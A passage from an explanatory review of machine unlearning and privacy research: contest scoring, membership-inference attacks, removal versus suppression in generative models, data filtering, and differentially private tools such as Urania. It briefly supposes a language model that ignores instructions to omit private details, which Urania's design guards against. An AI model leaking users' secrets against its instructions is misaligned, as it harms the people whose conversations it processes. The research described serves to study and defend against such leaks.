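3. Try many rules for telling unlearned from retrained models by this number. Some rules use a single threshold, while others pick out the values between two thresholds. Convert each rule's error rates into an epsilon with the audit formula, and keep the largest.
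4. Award the photo 1 point if its epsilon is below 0.5, half a point if it is from 0.5 up to 1, a quarter from 1 up to 1.5, and so on. Average the points over all the forgotten photos.
5. Multiply the average by the unlearned models' accuracy on the retain set divided by the retrained models' accuracy. Do the same for accuracy on new test photos.

The points equal 2/2^n, where n is the bin number, counting from 1. Triantafillou and colleagues print a formula for n that starts at 0, which would double every score, but the best bin is worth 1 point in the worked examples in the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition document.

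Suppose the strongest attack on one photo has false positive and false negative rates of 10% each. The photo's epsilon is then 2.2, which falls in the fifth bin and scores 1/16 of a point. A photo for which both rates are 40% has an epsilon of about 0.4 and scores a full point. If half the forget set is like the first photo and half like the second, the average score is about 0.53. If the unlearned models are 95% as accurate as the retrained ones on the retain set and 96% as accurate on the test photos, the final score is 0.53 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.48.

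Because the score is an average, it can hide serious failures. Before the accuracy penalty, a method that protects 90% of the photos perfectly and leaves the rest fully exposed scores about 0.9, while one that keeps the attacker's error rates at 35% for every photo scores only 0.5. The organizers considered scoring each method by its least-protected photo instead, but feared that this would be too pessimistic and make it hard to tell methods apart. DP, by contrast, protects everybody to the same standard.

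### What the contest found

After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with five established methods, using many more models. Several entries beat all the established methods, even though the researchers had tuned those methods to the contest's score. Most entries first damaged the model to erase the forgotten data, for instance by resetting some layers or adding noise to the weights. They then repaired it by training on the retain set.

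The entry with the best forgetting score, Sebastian, pruned 99% of the weights before the repair. It also lost the most to the accuracy penalty. When the researchers tried the methods on handwritten characters with little or no retuning, Sebastian remained among the strongest. Some other leading entries did worse than an older method that gives the forgotten examples random labels before training on the retain set.

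The results also cast doubt on the "accuracy gap", perhaps the most common measure of forgetting. It is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Retrained models got 85.6% of the forgotten photos right, and models given only extra training on the retain set got 93.6% right, a gap of 8 points. Methods with similar gaps often had very different forgetting scores. The gap compares only averages, so it can be zero even if an attacker can easily tell the unlearned models from the retrained ones by their confidence on individual photos.

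Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the contestants had an advantage because they designed their methods to do well on this score. The study also used only one type of network and two datasets. The contest used a single original model, which underestimated one of the leading entries, but versions of the test that used many original models and needed less computation ranked the methods much as the full version did.

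The amount of computation is a bigger problem. The most careful version of the test, with 1,024 models in each group and 20 repetitions, required 20,480 models trained on all the data and as many trained without the forget set. Retraining would take less computation than running this test for every deletion request. A developer could test a method once and then rely on it, but only if its performance carried over to new data and new forget sets. The uneven results on handwriting suggest that this is not a safe assumption.

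### Stronger attacks

Many earlier studies used much weaker tests than the contest did. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, criticized tests that apply the same attack to every example. Suppose a model is 99% confident about an ordinary photo of a dog whether or not it trained on that photo. For an unusual dog photo, its confidence is 40% if it never saw the photo and 70% if it saw and then unlearned it. No single threshold works well for both photos, but a 55% threshold used only for the unusual photo would reveal whether the model had trained on it.

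Hayes and colleagues built a separate attack for each example and tested this approach on image classifiers. Before unlearning, attackers could identify members of the training set more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, a standard attack was right less than 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The tailored attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the standard attack's. The standard attack ranked the methods in a similar order, so a test that needs less compute may still help in choosing between them.

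Unlearning also weakened privacy for people who had not asked for it. With each of the two best methods, the attack became more successful on over half the retained examples, and with another method, on nearly 70%. A likely reason is that many methods train further on the retain set, which makes the model memorize it more. The contest would not have caught this because it tested the models' accuracy on retained photos but not how much the models revealed about those photos.

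The researchers then fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, and tried to unlearn the invented ones. For invented personal facts and false answers, the tailored attack was always at least 80% accurate. After two passes through the data, one method hid random strings of characters well, but by the tenth pass they were as exposed as before unlearning, because the model had become so bad at predicting them that they stood out from strings it had never seen. Examples reach the right stopping point at different times, so the researchers tried leaving out each string once it got there. But training on the other strings kept pushing it past that point, and the attack was still over 75% accurate.

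These criticisms do not apply directly to the contest's forgetting score, which already used a separate attack for each photo. Triantafillou and Hayes worked on both papers. The tailored attack is not the strongest possible, because it assumes the models' outputs follow bell curves, and Hayes and colleagues found cases where unlearning produced other shapes.

### What the tests should measure

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) questions what such attacks measure. It separates privacy, meaning whether an attacker can tell that an example was once in the data, from efficacy, meaning whether the example's influence is gone. An example can be hard to detect even though its influence remains. For instance, an ordinary photo that barely affects the model is hard to detect even if the unlearning method does nothing.

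Shi, Liu and Wang, in *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Machine Unlearning*, describe "fake unlearning", in which a model misclassifies a forgotten example but still treats the correct label as a plausible answer. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. It need not be one under the contest's definition, since models retrained without the forgotten faces still put most of them in the right age group.

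Tests that use only a model's outputs can also miss information that remains inside it. A network can pass some of these tests after changes to only its last layer, even though the earlier layers still hold everything they learned from the data it was meant to forget. The contest's attacks also used only outputs, partly because comparing millions of weights directly is difficult.

In *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) try to give these tests a firmer theoretical basis by treating them as a game between the unlearning method and an attacker. They still describe reliable evaluation as an open research question.

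## What unlearning and other privacy tools can promise for generative AI

The model in the unlearning contest could give only ten answers, while language and image models can produce almost anything. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning cannot reliably keep unwanted material out of these models' outputs, though many people hope it will. Kairouz and his co-authors are experts in machine learning, law and policy. They posted the paper in December 2024, revised it in October 2025 and published it in the NeurIPS 2025 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment.

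### Removal and suppression

Much of the interest in unlearning comes from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, though that is still disputed. Deleting a whole model because one of thousands of people objects would be extreme, so researchers looked for ways to eliminate one person's influence on it, which is called removal.

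Generative AI gave unlearning a second goal, suppression, which means making certain outputs less likely. A developer can train the model further so that it avoids a topic, or leave the model unchanged and filter what reaches the user. Most unlearning methods for generative AI do one or the other. Cooper and colleagues think these methods have less in common with forgetting than with alignment, the training that steers a model toward the behavior its developer wants.

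Removal works only on data that are actually in the training set, but a model can also combine them into something new. If one document says that Carlos will be at Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may work out which city Carlos will be in. No document states this, so there is nothing to delete. Cooper and colleagues call it latent information. They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does:

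1. Suppression is not removal. The model may still contain the data, which matters if a law requires deletion.
2. Removal does not ensure suppression. The model can produce something similar by generalizing from the remaining data.
3. Models are not their outputs. An output also depends on the prompt, and users can type in the very facts that the developer removed.
4. Outputs are not their uses. People can put harmless text to harmful use, and changing the model can't prevent that.
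5. Unlearning has side effects. It often changes answers about other subjects, in ways that are hard to predict.

### A phone number, a diagnosis and a mouse

If a company deletes every document containing Susan's phone number and retrains its model, the new model could still generate her number by chance, because it has learned the format of phone numbers. If it has the right area code and picks the other seven digits at random, it will be right about once in ten million tries, and users will have no way to recognize the correct number. Its output reveals no more about Susan's number than about the number of someone who was never in the data. The company therefore can't promise that her number will never appear, but few people need that promise. A more serious risk is that the company overlooks a copy of the number somewhere in an enormous dataset.

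The health example is stronger. A company retrains its model without one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers that person's health status. The inference can be accurate and harmful, and DP would not prevent it, as in the earlier example of the medical study. Removal is the wrong goal in this case because even retraining from scratch, which is perfect unlearning by the contest's definition, does not prevent the inference.

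The third example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still draws a recognizable Mickey. Its training data included photos people had taken of him, at Disney World for instance, so the model did not work out his appearance from unrelated pictures. Nobody tested whether it could still draw him without those photos. The example shows how hard it is to decide which data to remove. Filtering by license misses the vacation photos, and excluding every cartoon mouse removes a lot of harmless material.

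### Deletion, copyright and dangerous knowledge

Under data deletion law, the right method depends on the complaint. If a company used somebody's data without consent, it may have to remove the data, because hiding it from users doesn't undo the unauthorized use. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90, and retraining a large model for every request is rarely practical. If the complaint is that strangers can look something up, suppression may be enough. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to search engines in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain results from people searching in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Google's measures had to prevent access or "at the very least, seriously discourage" it. A drawback of filters is that the company may have to keep the information in order to recognize and block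 it.

In US copyright law, an output can infringe if its expression is "substantially similar" to a protected work, but a parody may be fair use. Courts struggle with these judgments, and no formula captures them. An unlearning method will therefore block some lawful pictures and let through some unlawful ones, so using one doesn't prove that a company complies with the law.

Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove from a model because much of it can be derived from material with ordinary uses. Removing a whole school subject would make the model much less useful, while removing only the plainly dangerous documents may leave enough to work out the rest. The danger also depends on what the user already knows. Policymakers therefore can't rely on unlearning alone to make a model safe.

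### What the paper recommends

Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to test each method against a specific law, because a method that satisfies one law may be useless under another. They also recommend judging the whole system, including its filters and terms of use, not just the model. This is harder with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters.

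They advise policymakers to accept reasonable best efforts. A regulator might require a company to remove certain data and suppress related outputs, but not impose massive fines if similar outputs still appear. This is more realistic than demanding perfection, but it leaves judges and regulators to decide how much effort is enough.

### Has unlearning improved since?

Cooper and colleagues thought it "unlikely that technical solutions for unlearning will improve significantly anytime soon". Two years after they first posted the paper, that prediction has mostly held for models that are already trained. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on a benchmark about fictional authors. They checked whether each method made the model forget the chosen data, preserved its other knowledge, hid which data it had forgotten, and gave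 the provider evidence of the deletion. No method passed all four tests, though four methods failed only one. Ten of the eleven failed to preserve other knowledge well enough, which supports the warning about side effects.

Tiwary and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the original model drafts an answer and the system compares how likely the original and unlearned models are to produce it. If the draft is much more likely under the original model, it probably contains forgotten material, so the system rejects it and tries again. This improved the average scores on all four tests. But the original model still generates the answers, and it retains everything it learned from the deleted data. The method is closer to suppression than to removal, so it would not satisfy a law that requires the data's influence to be gone.

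Developers can now truly remove data from a model if they prepare for it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that logs the examples, random seeds and learning rates used at each step while training existing models further. To delete some examples, the system returns to a checkpoint saved before any of them were used, then repeats the later steps with those examples replaced by blanks that have no effect. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separate run without the deleted examples bit for bit.

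This works only for data used while the log was running, and it can take almost as much computation as repeating the whole run. If each example appears once, at a random point, deleting one means repeating half the run on average. Deleting 99 examples means repeating about 99% of the run, because at least one of them probably appeared near the start.

Filtering data before training has produced more encouraging results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on a dangerous topic before training 6.9-billion-parameter models. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the topic, with no observed loss of other abilities, and the effect lasted much better than fixes applied after training. So developers can suppress a subject to a useful degree if they remove enough related material. But the models could still use facts supplied in the prompt, which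 is consistent with the third mismatch.

Finer filters do less damage to the knowledge a model is meant to keep. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words or word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their models kept more knowledge of biology than models trained with whole documents removed. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. An unfiltered model could match the medical knowledge of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. They also tested whether a model has to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Models trained with the finer filter learned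 to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, strengthened the effect of filtering by also suppressing the topic during training, in models with up to about 1 billion parameters. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that although filtering weakened the targeted ability in specialized biology models, the effect did not last.

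These results make the outlook for new models better than the forecast suggests, but they do little for someone who asks a company to delete their data from a model it has already trained.

### The case for unlearning

Defenders of removal can reply that several of the mismatches concern goals that removal was never meant to achieve. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve "unlearning" for deleting a precisely defined set of data and would judge it by comparison with retraining. By that standard, unlearning has not failed when a model infers a stranger's health from other people's data.

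They also describe a problem that suppression can't solve. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematics solutions that it had no right to use. It could block the model from repeating those solutions, but the model would keep the skill it gained from them. Only removal would take away that unfair benefit, and comparing the model with one retrained without the solutions shows how much of the skill to remove.

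*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, calls suppression "a more pragmatic alternative" because complete removal is difficult to guarantee and can make a model less useful. For somebody who mainly wants a chatbot to stop repeating their address, a good filter may provide most of the benefit right away.

The best legal argument for unlearning is that an imperfect method can still be worth having if the realistic alternatives are destroying a useful model and doing nothing. Regulators may order a company to destroy an entire model, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) argue that the remedy should be proportionate to the harm, with targeted unlearning for some violations and destruction of the model for more serious ones. They suggest using the more rigorous methods for legally significant requests and filters for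 everyday protection. This is compatible with Cooper and colleagues' advice, since both groups see unlearning as one partial remedy among several.

In practice, companies rely on suppression. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, brought together technical experts and data protection regulators from around the world. Gray and Smith (2025) report in *Technologist Roundtable* that the group agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most used filters instead. One expert objected that people should care about what a model stores even if the model rarely reveals it. Gray and Smith take no position on whether a model legally contains personal data, which affects whether a deletion request applies to the model.

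Regulators and courts have addressed related questions. California's privacy regulators treat inferences about a consumer as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile, which could cover cases like the health example. Courts had so far rejected copyright claims that generative models are derivative works, or that all their outputs are, according to Cooper and colleagues' 2025 revision.

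### Private substitutes for users' instructions

Kairouz has also worked on methods that limit what generative AI reveals about people in the first place. Google Research lists him as an author of the four works below.

Companies collect the instructions that people type into chatbots and pay workers to annotate them to train better models. Training the model with DP does not protect users from those workers, who read the instructions before training begins. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), which Kairouz wrote with Da Yu, Sewoong Oh and Zheng Xu, proposes giving the workers artificial instructions instead. A company trains a generator on the real instructions with DP, uses it to write new ones, and filters these so that their overall mix resembles that of the real instructions. Because DP already covers the artificial instructions, reading or annotating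 them causes no further loss of privacy for users.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered instructions instead of the unfiltered set raised its win rate against a comparison model by 8.6% in relative terms. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the private method gave results comparable to those from real instructions without privacy protection.

### Summarizing chatbot use

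Companies also want to know what people use chatbots for. Anthropic's Clio system has a language model summarize conversations and leave out private details. It groups similar summaries and publishes descriptions of the large groups. This can work well, but the protection depends on the language model following its instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, whose co-authors include Kairouz, designed an alternative with a DP guarantee:

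1. A language model summarizes each conversation, and another model turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A DP algorithm finds the centers of groups of similar conversations.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The system counts them, adds noise and keeps the most common.
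5. A language model writes a description of each group from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

The last step keeps users' secrets from the language model, so even a badly behaved model can't put them in the description. The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for finding the centers, estimating the sizes and counting the keywords. If the keyword list is made from private conversations, making it requires separate privacy protection.

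The guarantee covers only the published descriptions. The company's systems still process the original conversations, so users have to trust the company with them. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for people who use the chatbot often.

Google has since used Urania to analyze 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). Kairouz was not an author of this study. Without looking at any individual prompt or image, the researchers sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups and compared how often users asked for changes such as a new background or different lighting. The total epsilon was at most 0.04. If delta is negligible, an attacker who tries to tell whether one conversation is in the data, with equal rates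 of false positives and false negatives, will be wrong at least 49% of the time. For somebody with ten conversations in the data, epsilon could reach 0.4, which lowers that minimum to about 40% but is still strong protection. Other researchers have also begun to build on Urania, and *SHIP* (2026) uses it as one of five methods for comparison.

### When a stronger model doesn't help

Another of Kairouz's projects generates artificial tables, such as fake customer records with roughly the same statistics as the real ones. Many methods do this by fine-tuning a large model with DP, which is impossible if the model's owner does not release the weights. Kairouz and his co-authors developed two methods that only need to send requests to the model. One adapts Private Evolution, in which a model proposes artificial records and a private comparison with the real data determines which ones to build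 on. For tables, they measure similarity by how well the artificial data can be used to answer questions an analyst might ask.

They found that access to a powerful language model did not always produce better tables than established methods that don't use one. A company that wants private artificial tables should therefore try the simpler methods before paying for a stronger model.

### Agents and the right flow of information

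AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, raise a different privacy problem. An agent that books a medical appointment may have to tell the clinic about the user's symptoms. If it also has to move a work meeting, it should not tell the user's employer about the symptoms. DP is little help here because it adds noise, and the clinic needs the exact details.

*Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a 2026 manuscript by Kairouz and some 50 co-authors, approaches privacy through contextual integrity, a theory developed by one of the co-authors, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its social setting. Whether it fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms they share it. Describing symptoms can therefore be appropriate in a message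 to a doctor but not in one to a manager.

The manuscript argues that developers should build agents that understand such norms and follow them by design. It sets out open research problems and doesn't offer a finished method. Norms differ between communities and change over time, so a developer can't reduce them to a single number like epsilon.
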